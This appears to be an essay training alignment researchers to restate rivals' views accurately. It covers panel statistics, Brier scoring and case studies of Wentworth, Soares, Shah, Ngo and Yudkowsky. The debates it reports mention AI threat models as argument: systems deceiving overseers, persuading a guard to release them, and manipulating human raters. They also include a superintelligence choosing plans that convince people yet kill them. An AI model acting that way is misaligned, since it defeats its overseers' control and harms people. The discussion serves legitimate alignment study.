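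But this design produces a lot of reading. A reader of Econlib (2011) trying to judge Libresco's entries complained that fifteen participants were far too many to keep apart. The following year Libresco gave each entry its own survey, and as she reported in Patheos' *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012), the number of judges fell steeply from the early entries to the late ones. A single survey would have let her calculate each judge's accuracy, but she expected fewer people to start it. She picked winners using only the votes of people who belonged to the group in question. Six short answers are about as many as a busy researcher will read with equal care. The mentor should give each judge the answers in a different order so that the same one doesn't always come last.

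### What a panel's votes can show

Take an invented panel of six answers, one of them the mentee's, and twelve holders who each pick the answer they think is fake. If they are all guessing independently, each has a one-in-six chance of picking hers, so 2 correct picks are expected on average. The chance of exactly *k* correct picks is

C(12, *k*) × (1/6)^*k* × (5/6)^(12 − *k*),

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of twelve. Adding up the cases from five to twelve gives about 3.6 per cent. Five correct picks would therefore be fairly good evidence that the judges noticed something. Four would be much weaker, since twelve guessers make four or more correct picks about 12.5 per cent of the time.

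Fewer than five correct picks wouldn't show that she had passed. If each judge had a 40 per cent chance of spotting her, well above the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing, twelve judges would still make four or fewer correct picks about 44 per cent of the time.

Twelve judges and five genuine authors make seventeen people, which may be more than a small school can supply. But with only three judges, a mentor learns very little. Three judges guessing at random would all miss the impostor 58 per cent of the time (5/6 cubed), while three who each have a 40 per cent chance of spotting her would all miss 22 per cent of the time (0.6 cubed). If the mentor considered these two cases equally likely beforehand, three misses should raise his confidence that the judges couldn't tell her from the genuine authors from 50 to about 73 per cent, which is useful but too weak to cite as a credential.

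These calculations also assume that the judges' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they all read the same six texts. If one genuine answer is short and dull, most of them may pick it, and the mentee will go undetected. So the mentor should check how many votes each of the six answers received. If the mentee gets four votes and a genuine author gets five, the votes probably weren't random, but the judges still failed to tell the impostor from a genuine author.

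Collins and colleagues use a different score, because their judges compare one impostor with one genuine player. To calculate the pass rate, they subtract the number of wrong guesses from the number of right ones, divide by the total number of judgements, including "don't know", and subtract the result from 1. For example, if 12 of 20 judgements are right, 6 are wrong and 2 are undecided, the pass rate is 1 − 6/20, or 70 per cent. A rate of 100 per cent means that there were as many right guesses as wrong ones, and zero means that the judges were always right. As a rule of thumb, Collins and colleagues expect differences of 10 to 15 percentage points to be statistically significant with samples of 200 dialogues, which a programme producing ten dialogues a year would need twenty years to collect.

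### Scoring predictions

Forecasters commonly score probabilities with the Brier score. For each question, the scorer writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts this from the stated probability, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average over all *n* questions:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25 whatever happens.

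Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the mentee predicts a holder's answers to ten yes-or-no questions. She gives 80 per cent to the answer she expects each time, and she is right about seven. Each correct forecast adds (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. The total is 0.28 + 1.92 = 2.20, so her average score is 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50 per cent.

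One more mistake would have given her 0.28, which is worse than the score for claiming to know nothing. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer and gave each 80 per cent confidence would match or beat her about 17 per cent of the time, by getting seven or more right. A mentee who is right 80 per cent of the time would get six or fewer right in about 12 per cent of such tests. Ten questions can't reliably separate these people, let alone rank two mentees who scored 0.22 and 0.16. Forty questions would do better, because a coin-tosser gets at least 28 of 40 right less than 1 per cent of the time. But few holders will answer forty questions, and forty similar questions provide less evidence than forty independent ones.

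A mentee can also get a low score without understanding the holder's view. If the holder answers "yes" to eight of the ten questions, someone who guesses only that most answers are "yes" and forecasts 80 per cent for every question scores 0.16. The mentor should therefore balance the list between likely "yes" and "no" answers. He could also ask the mentee for forecasts before she starts reading, to see how much she already knew. A second holder of the same view could predict the first one's answers, providing a baseline like the genuine entries in a blind test. If that second holder is a close colleague of the first and scores 0.20, the mentee's 0.22 looks fairly good.

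Even a short list of questions can reveal a serious misunderstanding. If a participant assigns 95 per cent confidence to four answers and three are wrong, she has misunderstood something basic, and those three questions are worth discussing without a statistical test. For training, these confident mistakes are more useful than the average score.

Judges in a blind test can give probabilities too, as they did in the vegetarian test, and the mentor can score them in the same way. Caplan said he wouldn't call any answer in Libresco's test with more than 80 per cent certainty, and a plain vote would not have shown that doubt. But the mentor shouldn't simply give more weight to confident judges, because confidence was unrelated to accuracy overall among the readers of the Democratic and Republican statements.

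### A constructed example

This example is invented, and no prosaic researcher has judged it. The mentee from agent foundations states that alignment methods should be competitive, a claim many prosaic researchers would recognise.

The prompt:

> In no more than 150 words, explain why a prosaic researcher wants alignment methods to be competitive, meaning that systems built with them are about as capable and cheap as systems built without them. Write an explanation he would accept as his own view, and don't evaluate it. Then say whether he would work on a new method that makes models reliably admit when they don't know something but doubles the cost of running them.

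Her weak answer:

> Companies won't use a method that makes their products worse, so I only look for methods that barely reduce performance. In return, I accept rough safeguards instead of proofs, because an aligned system is useless if it can't compete.
>
> He wouldn't work on the new method, because no company would pay for it.

The holder's corrections:

| Her claim | Mark | His comment |
|---|---|---|
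| Companies won't use a method that makes products worse | Partly right | Some would, and laws might make others do it. I worry about the ones that still don't. |
| He only looks for methods that cost almost nothing | Wrong | I'd work on an expensive method if I thought the cost would fall. I'm put off by costs that grow as models get more capable. |
| He accepts weaker guarantees in return | Wrong | In return for what? If somebody had a proof that covered the systems I work on, I'd take it. I don't think anyone has one to offer. |
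| An aligned system that can't compete is useless | Wrong | It could still do a lot of good, including alignment research. I'd call it a partial success. |
| He wouldn't work on the new method | Wrong | I'd start on Monday. I'd want to know whether it still only doubles the cost for a much bigger model. |

Her better answer:

> If the safe way to build a powerful system costs ten times as much as the unsafe way, some developers will choose the unsafe way, and the careful ones will fall behind. So the cost of a method affects how much safety we get, and I treat reducing that cost as part of the technical problem. I care most about whether the extra cost grows as systems become more capable, because that would increase the pressure to drop the method. A safe system that isn't fully competitive can still be useful, for instance in alignment research. Competitiveness would matter less if governments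 could reliably stop everyone from building the unsafe version.

The holder marks all of this right. He then describes a second method that has the same benefit and adds only 5 per cent to the cost today, but whose extra cost has doubled with each new generation of models, and asks her which method he would rather work on. She answers that he would choose the first if its cost stays at double, because at this rate the second would add 80 per cent after four more generations and 160 per cent after five. She says he would switch to the second if someone showed him how to stop its extra cost from growing. He marks that right as well.

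She then takes out the page about her own view. It includes the claim that prosaic researchers "settle for" methods without proofs. That phrase implies that proofs were available and the researchers turned them down.

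## Example: agent foundations researchers state their rivals' views

Two theoretical alignment researchers have published long descriptions of other people's views, and some of those people or their colleagues replied. In June 2024 John Wentworth, who works on a theory of how minds form concepts, published *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* and *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Eliezer Yudkowsky is also a theorist but far more pessimistic than Wentworth, and Paul Christiano is the best-known advocate of prosaic alignment. In July 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed about a dozen plans by other researchers. Neither author was doing a training exercise or claimed to have passed an ITT, but a mentee can still learn from the replies, because they show what an able and well-read researcher gets wrong when nobody checks the draft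 first.

### Wentworth on Yudkowsky

Wentworth pictures two people's models as copies of one computer program, and a delta as a parameter with a different value in each copy. To test a guess about a delta, he changes the parameter in his own model and checks whether he reaches the other person's conclusions. He says in both posts that this isn't an attempt at an ITT, because he keeps his own "usual frames".

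Wentworth thinks the parameter for Yudkowsky is the natural abstraction hypothesis. Roughly, this is the idea that facts about the world determine which concepts are useful, so very different minds that learn about the same world end up with many of the same concepts. If that is true, most human concepts have a reliable and fairly short translation into a powerful AI's internal terms, and engineers can hope to find the AI's version of "human" and aim the system at it. Wentworth expects the hypothesis to hold. He thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects it, at least where it matters, citing a passage where Yudkowsky calls an AI's thinking "utterly alien".

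He then supposes that no faithful translation exists. Nobody could give the AI human values, or even get it to follow instructions reliably, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would care about its own category of "humans", and it might replace people with something that fits the category but needs fewer resources. Tools for reading its internals would find only loose correlations with human concepts. Wentworth concludes that a 99 per cent chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world, and he puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right about the hypothesis at about 10 to 20 per cent.

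In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI, because electrons belong to the purely predictive side of understanding nature. He expects human and AI concepts to match less well when they concern what one can do, and least well when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. He considers both human values and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

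Wentworth identified the right area but described it too coarsely. This looks like an error of compression, and he had warned readers that his doom story was oversimplified, but it still affected the discussion. One reader objected that an AI with concepts wholly unlike ours couldn't understand our physics books and would have to rebuild science slowly from scratch. That objection is good against the simplified story but weak against Yudkowsky's own view, since the AI he describes may well have the concept of an electron. Another reader asked whether an AI that lacks the concept "easy to understand" would be any good at talking a human guard into releasing it. This question applies to Yudkowsky's actual view, and the reader could ask it only because Yudkowsky had written the correction.

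Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can robustly point a system in any direction its builders intend, even if a translation exists, and he guessed that more of the disagreement was about this. Wentworth replied that they probably hardly differ on that point, because he doesn't expect machine-learning training to do it either and puts his hopes mostly in other methods. He said this was where he differed from more optimistic people, and named "Quintin", presumably the shard theorist Quintin Pope.

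Yudkowsky had misjudged Wentworth. Someone can say with authority whether a restatement of his own view is right, but he is partly guessing about the writer when he says where they differ. A mentee who asks him to confirm how their views differ should therefore check his answer against her own beliefs.

They still disagree about how far the concepts that matter for alignment are reflective in Yudkowsky's sense, and about what follows if they are. One reader argued that an AI that predicts human behaviour would need to represent human values anyway, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. The reader acknowledged that this would make the values available inside the system without making the system care about them.

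### Wentworth on Christiano

"Verification is easier than generation" means that checking a solution takes less work than producing one. For example, checking a finished crossword is easier than solving it. This matters in alignment because many prosaic researchers expect people to hand some of the research to AI systems and check the results.

Wentworth knew that Christiano had put it this way, but guessed that the underlying intuition was the stronger claim that verification is generally easy, which would make delegation workable in some deep sense. Wentworth disagrees and cites household objects as evidence. He says that if he picked one at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He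 thinks Christiano regards such cases as exceptions.

Wentworth traces several larger disagreements to this one. If people can't tell what is wrong with a refrigerator, they won't be able to tell what is wrong with alignment research they have outsourced to an AI. Large organisations will work badly too, because they rely on layers of delegation. And the world's software will be full of unnoticed inefficiencies, so an AI that is better than people at writing algorithms will quickly find huge improvements, and progress will be abrupt. If verification is easy, users will already have complained about the bad software, and progress will be smoother, as Christiano expects. Wentworth put the probability that Christiano is basically right about verification at approximately zero.

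The most detailed objection came from a commenter whom a later reply calls "Rohin", evidently Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had debated similar questions with Yudkowsky in the 2021 MIRI conversations. Shah said that Wentworth had replaced a comparative claim with an absolute one. He said he doesn't much care whether a refrigerator has flaws that buyers miss, unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

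Suppose it takes 40 hours to find a refrigerator's worst flaw and 4,000 hours to design a better refrigerator. Verification is then a hundred times easier than generation, but it still isn't easy for a buyer who has two hours to spend on the purchase, because he won't find the flaw. Let *v* be the time needed to check, *g* the time needed to produce, and *b* the time the person checking has. Christiano's phrase means that *v* < *g*, whereas Wentworth's version means that *v* ≤ *b*. The flaws in Wentworth's household goods are evidence against the second inequality but provide very little evidence about the first.

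Wentworth has a reasonable answer, which he gave to another critic. To argue against outsourcing alignment, he needs only one property that is both necessary for survival and hard to check. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether it will build another AI. If people can't practically check for deception, the fact that building an honest system themselves would be even harder doesn't reassure him.

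Someone choosing between outsourcing research and doing the same research by hand needs to know whether *v* < *g*, while someone deciding whether to build the system at all needs to know whether *v* ≤ *b*. Shah said he was treating AI progress as something he couldn't affect, which leaves only the first choice. He also acknowledged that the difficulty of verification matters to whether to work on slowing progress down. So part of the dispute is probably about which decision the slogan is meant to guide.

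Shah barely mentions verification in his own case for outsourcing, which differs from the argument Wentworth attributed to his opponents. Shah expects AI to improve without an enormous sudden leap and to raise new alignment problems as it does. At some point people will have systems twice as smart as themselves and will need to align systems four times as smart. If they have aligned the first systems, using them for research must improve the odds. If they haven't, further research by humans alone probably wouldn't have changed much. This last claim seems weaker than the one before it, because research that looks good but is wrong might persuade a company to continue when it would otherwise have stopped.

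This error probably came from Wentworth's framing, since he was looking for a change to his own model that would produce Christiano's conclusions. In his model, the success of delegation depends on whether the person delegating knows what to look for, so he had to change that. He did conclude that outsourcing makes sense, but Shah reaches that conclusion for different reasons. If AI went from roughly human to vastly superhuman in one leap, Shah's argument would lose its main premise, but a person who simply found verification easy would have no obvious reason to stop delegating. Matching a rival's conclusions is weak evidence of having found his reasons, especially when the writer knew the conclusions beforehand.

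One critic also complained that Wentworth had illustrated Christiano's approach with HCH, a thought experiment in which a person passes parts of a question to assistants, who pass on smaller parts in turn. The critic said that HCH was eight years old and asked why Wentworth hadn't discussed later work from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that Christiano founded.

### Onlookers and holders

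The moderator who featured the Christiano post on LessWrong praised its simplicity. He thought it fairly accurate to say that one difference captured much of what separates the two men's work. Another reader said they understood both men better, if Wentworth had summarised Christiano well, and added that "it feels right". But the moderator also invited someone from Christiano's side, perhaps from ARC, to say whether the description was correct.

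A commenter replied that it wasn't accurate at all, though he doubted he could explain the disagreement well enough to be productive. Others in the thread call him Mark, and he is apparently Mark Xu, who says in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies* that he spends most of his time on ARC's agenda. He later explained that he doesn't think Christiano considers verification easy in general. For example, he said Christiano does well at hiring because Christiano recognises how hard it is to tell whether someone is good at their job.

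Another participant then questioned Xu about deception, and the exchange also tested Wentworth's claim that ease of verification is the primary difference between him and Christiano. Xu thought that selecting against deceptive behaviour during training had a fairly low chance of working by itself. He was more hopeful that researchers could learn how often a training process produces deceptive systems, and stop using it until they understood it better. The participant agreed about the low odds but doubted that companies would stop. If Wentworth had been right, the two should have disagreed over how well people can check a system. They disagreed mainly over politics, and the participant took this as evidence against Wentworth's claim. This was only one conversation, and Xu isn't Christiano, but a stated difference should predict where people disagree on a new case.

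Christiano didn't reply, as a critic of the moderator's decision pointed out. Another commenter said he had stopped discussing AI safety in public after he went to work for the US government, so his published writing was well behind his current beliefs. His silence isn't evidence either way. Xu and Shah can judge a statement of the general view, which they largely share, but they are less reliable judges of what Christiano personally thinks. Xu said he was more comfortable answering for himself.

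After hearing the objections, the moderator thought it more likely that he had made a mistake. He still gave at least a 35 per cent chance that, if people understand Christiano's perspective much better in five years, the post will look like a good pointer to it.

Several onlookers found the claim vague, and one wanted to know exactly what Wentworth meant by a "bad" product. Others approved because the post was clear and tied many disagreements together, but they had no easy way to notice that Shah's main reason was missing. Caplan's early commenter expected an impostor to fool his own side more easily than the side he was imitating, and something similar seems to have happened here, though Wentworth wasn't trying to imitate anyone.

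Shah has since described his view in more detail in *rohinmshah's shortform*, in a note from 2025 or later disputing someone's account of how he sees AI-driven alignment research. He compares it to hiring. He wants to hire competent people, including people more competent than he is, because more work will get done, and done well. One risk he says he would have to mitigate is hiring somebody whose work looks good only because Shah is bad at evaluating it. He thinks the risks are more severe with AI.

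That is very close to Wentworth's worry about household goods, except that Shah sees it as a problem to manage when delegating, not a reason to avoid delegating. It also matches what Xu said about Christiano and hiring. Restating Shah's view as "verification is easy" would probably fail with him today, but "he would delegate even though verification is sometimes hard" might pass.

### Soares's survey

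Soares was worried about what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects an AI's abilities to start working suddenly in many domains outside its training, and he doesn't expect its alignment to carry over in the same way. He went through other people's plans and asked whether each would help with this. Most entries are short dialogues in which an imagined proponent, such as "Imaginary Owen", presents a plan and Soares responds.

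He said the imaginary people in his dialogues weren't the real ones, that he was probably misunderstanding some proposals, and that he had put less effort into passing their ITTs than would be virtuous. He had shown a few dialogues to the people concerned, found that this delayed publication, and didn't consult most of the others. By his count, nine or more of the approaches either assumed the main problem away or tried to get around it.

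One of these was *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper co-written by Owen Cotton-Barratt. Imaginary Owen suggests training powerful AI systems to be truthful and then asking them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to make a very capable system keep pursuing any chosen goal, even a simple one such as making as much diamond as possible. Truth is harder to specify than diamond, so he thinks the proposal assumes that this problem is already solved.

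A co-author of the paper, evidently Cotton-Barratt, answered in the first comment under the survey on the EA Forum. He said the paper wasn't trying to solve the hard part of alignment. He thought work on truthfulness could leave society better placed to deal with hard problems and attract talented people who wouldn't otherwise think about alignment. He described asking a fully truthful AI for help as more of a "hypothetical sideshow". He accepted that Soares could criticise him for choosing not to work on the hard part, but denied that he had missed the point.

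On LessWrong, the main author of the paper's appendix on alignment made the same correction. He also quoted the appendix, which said that truthfulness methods that keep working as systems grow more capable would be significant progress on alignment and might even solve it. So Soares had taken a possibility that the authors mentioned and presented it as the paper's purpose.

This error, too, seems to have come from framing, because Soares treated every plan as an answer to his own question. More space wouldn't have helped, and talking to the author apparently didn't either. Soares mentions that he had argued about truthfulness with Cotton-Barratt in person and had prompted him to say whether truth-telling might survive the left turn better than other goals, but he doesn't mention asking what the paper was for.

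Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman had more say in how Soares presented their views. Soares couldn't work out Armstrong's view from his publications, so he sent them his draft, and they asked him to quote them instead of paraphrasing. Armstrong explained that an AI often learns a simple stand-in for what people want, which works until the AI's picture of the world becomes more complicated. He wanted the AI's goals to update at the same time as that picture. In a small demonstration, a classifier was trained on images in which a face's expression always matched a written word. When shown a smiling face with the word "SAD", it was meant to recognise that the training labels could refer to either the expression or the word, and ask a human which one they meant.

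Soares summed this up as wanting alignment to generalise when capabilities do, and hoping to get image classifiers to ask about ambiguous data. The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the reason Armstrong gave for working with toy classifiers. After years on the problem, he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could for now, and that new theoretical insights would come from experiments. This is the premise a theorist is most likely to reject. The quotations protected Armstrong and Gorman from being misquoted and let readers spot the omission, but they couldn't show whether Soares had understood.

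Shortening the views distorted them more in an entry that Soares himself called "fairly straw". He combined Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, with Shah in a single speaker, whose plan was to train the system with some awareness of the dangers and "hope for the best". Soares was honest about the entry's weakness, but a reader learns very little from it about what either man thinks. Readers also oversimplified Soares's own views. One asked whether he meant that studying simpler minds was useless, since even a perfect understanding of chimpanzee brains might leave human behaviour unpredictable. Somebody who knew his views replied that "useless" was too strong. The question had turned a claim about degree into an absolute one, as with "easier" and "easy".

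Other disagreements in the survey would remain even if each side described the other's views accurately. Soares often says that a plan assumes the hard problem away because it relies on abilities growing gradually through training. A researcher who doesn't expect a sharp left turn would call this a disagreement about the future. In reply, Cotton-Barratt asks what exactly would count as such a turn and whether there will be one.

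Valuing accurate restatement doesn't guarantee it either. Rob Bensinger helped edit the survey and later argued for passing ITTs. In an EA Forum comment that was online by June 2026, he quotes part of a conversation in which a critic named Buck objected to his description of the views of someone named Will. Buck had thought the description a "ridiculous straw man" and at first suspected some mixture of dishonesty and sloppiness. He now guessed that Bensinger was genuinely confused about whether Will worried about AI takeover and wanted to avert it. Because Buck was speaking for Will, his objection doesn't establish whether Will himself would have called the description inaccurate. But it shows how easily readers can mistake a sincere misunderstanding for bad faith.

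### What a mentee should do differently

A mentee repeating Wentworth's exercise should first restate the rival view, and look for the delta only after someone who holds that view has accepted the restatement. Otherwise she will tend to choose whichever premise would change her own mind. When asked whether writing the posts had changed his views, Wentworth said mostly not, because he had known about these deltas for at least a couple of years. Choosing familiar views is fine for a public explanation, but a mentee would learn more from a view she can't yet explain.

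Before a mentee evaluates a view, she should ask its holder what problem his work is meant to solve. One email would probably have caught the mistake about *Truthful AI*. Soares concluded from the delay over Armstrong's section that checking every dialogue wasn't worth the time. That may be right for a survey of a dozen plans, but a mentee stating a single claim can wait a week for an answer.

Each time she shortens the draft, she should also check that words such as "easier", "most" and "usually" are still there, because they are easy to lose. If she gives a thoughtful person's central premise almost no chance of being true, she should reread the premise. He may be wrong, but she may also have written a stronger claim than he makes.

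She might restate the case for outsourcing alignment research as follows, using what Shah wrote in 2024 and later. The wording is invented, and nobody who holds this view has judged it.

> I expect AI to become more capable without one enormous leap, and I expect new alignment problems along the way. Once we have systems somewhat smarter than we are, I'd want their help aligning the next ones. If we've aligned the systems we have, their help improves our odds, and if we haven't, working without them probably wouldn't have saved us. Some of their work may look good only because we're bad at judging it, so we need safeguards, as we do when we hire people. I think checking work is usually easier than doing it, though not necessarily easy.

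The holder could then ask the mentee what he would do if progress did come in one leap. She should predict that he would rely much less on outsourcing, because the view she stated depends on having intermediate systems to help. A mentee who had written "he thinks verification is easy" would have no basis for that prediction.

One reader similarly suggested to Wentworth that if ease of verification affects people's views on shopping, markets and organisations, there should be many everyday questions that he and Christiano would answer differently. Wentworth agreed that his model was testable but said that testing it would take a lot of work, because it consists of weak claims about many things. A mentee can do a smaller version by predicting how the person who holds a view would answer five such questions. Shah's answers on organisations might have surprised the mentee. He thinks large bureaucracies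 often do better than small organisations, but he bases this on watching them, not on any view about verification, and he doubts that human bureaucracies tell us much about groups of AIs.

If the person whose view she is stating is unavailable, as Christiano was, a colleague who shares the view can check the draft. She should then date it, describe it as a statement of the shared view, and remove the absent person's name from any claim that only the colleague has confirmed. Once the draft has been accepted, she can say which sentence she rejects. Here that would probably be the one about working without AI help, because people without convincing but mistaken results to rely on might have decided not to build the next system.

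## Example: prosaic researchers state an agent foundations view

In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosted a series of written conversations about how hard alignment will be, and later published the logs. Yudkowsky argued that the problem is extremely hard. Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who both took deep learning seriously as a route to advanced AI, questioned him, summarised his case and asked him to correct the summaries. This wasn't a training exercise, but the logs include both the draft summaries and Yudkowsky's objections, so a reader can see whether a summariser understood each correction or just repeated it.

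Ngo and Shah had different doubts. In the first log, with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he had no particular solution in mind. He was uncertain how hard the problem would be, but thought the past decade's evidence pointed towards an easier one. Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that AI systems able to plan their way to large effects are scary, but saw a real chance that training would aim them at a good enough goal without much special effort. Soares moderated, and often said whether he recognised the view as his own.

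### From Shah's draft to the newsletter

On 6 November Shah emailed Yudkowsky and Ngo a summary he planned to publish in his Alignment Newsletter, and asked them to check it. He gave Yudkowsky's case in four steps:

1. Developers will keep improving AI until it is generally intelligent. Then either the world ends or somebody uses the AI for a "pivotal act", which stops everyone else from building a dangerous one.
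2. A pivotal act needs plans that anticipate obstacles and find ways around them. Yudkowsky calls the reasoning behind such plans consequentialist.
3. Training selects systems that can make these plans but doesn't determine what the plans aim at, and most goals give a system reasons to survive and seek power.
4. None of the remedies people have suggested seems to prevent this.

The third step ended with a prediction of catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals towards which plans are aimed". *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* records Yudkowsky's objection that he doesn't think in those terms and doesn't go around "randomly slicing away huge sections of the solution space". He proposed "we should expect an existential catastrophe by default" instead. Shah (2022) used exactly those words in issue 171 of the newsletter.

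The draft had named only one way out, so a reader could have concluded that Yudkowsky thought only work on goals was worth trying. The next day he listed several ideas, some of which weren't work on goals, such as changing a planner's code so that it doesn't search as hard as it can, or detecting when activity inside a network leaves the range it occupied during training. He didn't expect such ideas to save the world, but his argument didn't rule them out from the start.

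Shah noticed that the correction might also affect an earlier statement that selection "does not constrain the goals towards which those plans are aimed". He asked Yudkowsky whether to change it, adding that something like it seemed crucial to the argument. The published emails contain no answer, and the statement appeared in the newsletter unchanged.

A week later Shah was still asking about the same step. He wanted to know why a capable system would have a misaligned goal, and complained that the answers he got often described what a system would do if it already had one. Yudkowsky eventually gave two kinds of reason. The first is the red-exit problem from the mentee's steelman, where a system can learn a goal that only correlated with the intended one. Humans built Moon rockets without caring much about passing on their genes, which is what evolution selected them for. Shah's sentence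 covers this reason fairly well.

It doesn't cover the second. Human ratings of good and bad outcomes contain systematic errors, so a system that learned exactly what produces the ratings would learn that manipulating the raters earns a higher score. In this case training does constrain the goal, but the resulting goal is fatal. So the unchanged sentence was at best half right, even though the words next to it were Yudkowsky's own.

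Three other changes show how much a phrase can alter:

| Shah's draft | Published version | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| "His main argument" | "His argument in this dialogue" | Yudkowsky |
| AI that does better alignment research is "plausible, but seems unlikely" | AI that helps enough to matter is "almost certainly already dangerous" | Yudkowsky |
| "narrow AI systems" might save the world | systems "not of world-destroying intelligence and agency" might | Ngo |

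The first change matters to anyone who wants to refute Yudkowsky, because he chose these arguments to answer Ngo's questions and would have made others if someone else had been asking. A critic who refuted them might therefore leave most of his reasons for pessimism unanswered.

In the second row, Shah had a source for "plausible". Yudkowsky had told Ngo in September that one outcome was "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get", but Shah left out the word "miracles". The remark was also about an AI that designs nanotechnology without learning to understand people, and Yudkowsky had already said that alignment research would take an AI into more dangerous territory than that. The revision changes the reason given as well as the level of confidence. The reason in the draft is that AI built from shallow pattern-matching probably won't become good enough to help, while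 the reason in the published version is that AI good enough to help is also good enough to kill people. If a developer built an excellent automated alignment researcher, that would count against the first reason but not the second.

### Ngo's running summaries

Ngo had been through a similar process two months earlier. After the first debate, he summarized both sides in a shared document, and Yudkowsky commented in the margin. One sentence went through three versions in three days (Ngo and Yudkowsky). Ngo first summarized Yudkowsky's view as "our alignment techniques will not be good enough". Yudkowsky replied that they are "not presently on course to be good enough", and that the original wording amounted to lying down and dying. Ngo tried "will be very far from adequate", but Yudkowsky objected that "will" still made an unconditional prediction. Ngo asked whether adding "on our current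 trajectory" would fix it, and Yudkowsky said yes.

Ngo's second version made the shortfall bigger, as Yudkowsky had asked, but didn't make the forecast conditional on the current trajectory, which he had also asked for. A conditional forecast gives people a reason to change course. Without the condition, Yudkowsky comes across as a fatalist, and a reader may wonder why he bothers to argue.

Ngo hadn't yet learned the general rule behind that correction. On the day they settled the sentence, he made the same kind of mistake in his summary of the second debate. Yudkowsky changed "is so general" to "is by default so general", and "it'll be very hard to" to "I don't currently see how to". He also objected to being summarized as saying that "no training regime" would produce a certain safe pattern of thought, because he had meant the regimes people are likely to find first, in the few months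 or years before somebody else destroys the world.

Soares suggested, as a remedy he called "dorky", that Ngo state the recurring corrections outright, beginning with the point that Yudkowsky thinks almost any safety property is possible but that many desirable ones don't come by default and would take a worrying amount of time to master. Soares also thought Yudkowsky could admit that "you can't" is a reasonable abbreviation of this in a summary. That seems fair to both of them. The abbreviation does little harm if a reader only wants to know whether Yudkowsky is worried, but a lot if they are deciding what to work on. By November Ngo himself was describing how he kept saying "oh so you think X is impossible" and Yudkowsky kept answering that it was possible but really hard.

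Yudkowsky's other recurring correction was about emphasis. Ngo called consequentialism "the core concept" that people have trouble grasping, and Yudkowsky changed "the" to "a". Ngo called one thought experiment "particularly helpful", and Yudkowsky preferred "attempted explanatory" because he didn't think most readers had understood it. He wondered why Ngo kept treating anything Yudkowsky had said a sentence about as the "Key Thing", and connected this to a wider failure among effective altruists to pass "the MIRI ITT". He suggested, admitting that this was uncharitable, that people may enjoy picturing a rival as obsessed with an odd idea, or may prefer that picture to the possibility that they themselves are stuck on a minor point.

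Ngo had a simpler explanation. Yudkowsky had said that he came to understand the general idea by working out a time-travel story, and the thought experiment closely resembled that story. Consequentialism had also kept coming up. Ngo's inferences were sensible given what he had heard, but people in a conversation spend the most time on whatever the questioner finds hard. Yudkowsky eventually asked readers to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", because they had observed his reply but would have to guess at his state of mind to call it his main one.

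His rule prevents a common error, but a mentee who always followed it would only list replies and never commit to a model of how they fit together. She could report what he said in his own words, then add a separate, labelled guess about which claims the others depend on.

One correction concerned a quotation that was accurate but misleading without what came after it. Ngo's summary of an answer ended with Yudkowsky asking whether he could explain how he knew something and saying "I'm really not sure I can." In the original, he then tried at length to explain. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was probably right to leave out the attempt, but said the lead-in should go too, because on its own it gave a false picture of how hard he would try. Ngo deleted the lead-in.

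### Where correction stalled

Questions about new cases revealed misunderstandings that the summaries had not. During the second debate, Ngo asked why an AI that only writes plans for humans couldn't be "non-consequentialist" about which plans it writes. Yudkowsky asked him to predict the answer. Ngo predicted a respectable alignment argument about feedback: if people train the AI by rating its plans, it may learn to write plans that get good ratings instead of good plans. Yudkowsky was trying to teach him a different argument, and said in effect that he wanted to set the feedback problem aside. He argued that even a planner that did exactly what its makers asked would be choosing paths to outcomes, so the consequentialism was in the work and not in the system doing it.

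Shah had trouble with the same idea. His newsletter draft said that "the plan itself" is risky if people don't understand it and an AI made it for a goal they didn't intend. Yudkowsky commented on the surrounding sentences but not on that one. The next day Shah asked a question that someone who held the view wouldn't have expected. If powerful plans are dangerous in themselves, would a much more intelligent Yudkowsky be unable to write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and left the aliens free to correct him? Soares said Yudkowsky would be able to do it but not motivated to. Yudkowsky said the same about a fictional species that eats its babies, adding that he could help them on those terms if somebody bribed him enough.

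Shah then realised that he had wrongly taken "the plan itself is dangerous" to apply to any plan for building something like nanotechnology, whoever wrote it. He now thought it meant that reading a plan first gives people little protection, because a misaligned superintelligence would choose a plan that convinced them but still killed them. His draft was compatible with the better reading, so nobody would have found the mistake by checking its wording. The question about aliens revealed it because the two readings imply different answers.

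Shah also had a written hint in favour of the first reading. In notes for Ngo, Soares had said that a plan able to force history into a narrow band is in a sense "scary regardless of its source". Soares then explained that such a plan corrects its course towards some target, and that the worry comes from the target being free to vary. Someone who remembered only the quoted phrase would have made Shah's mistake when summarising the view.

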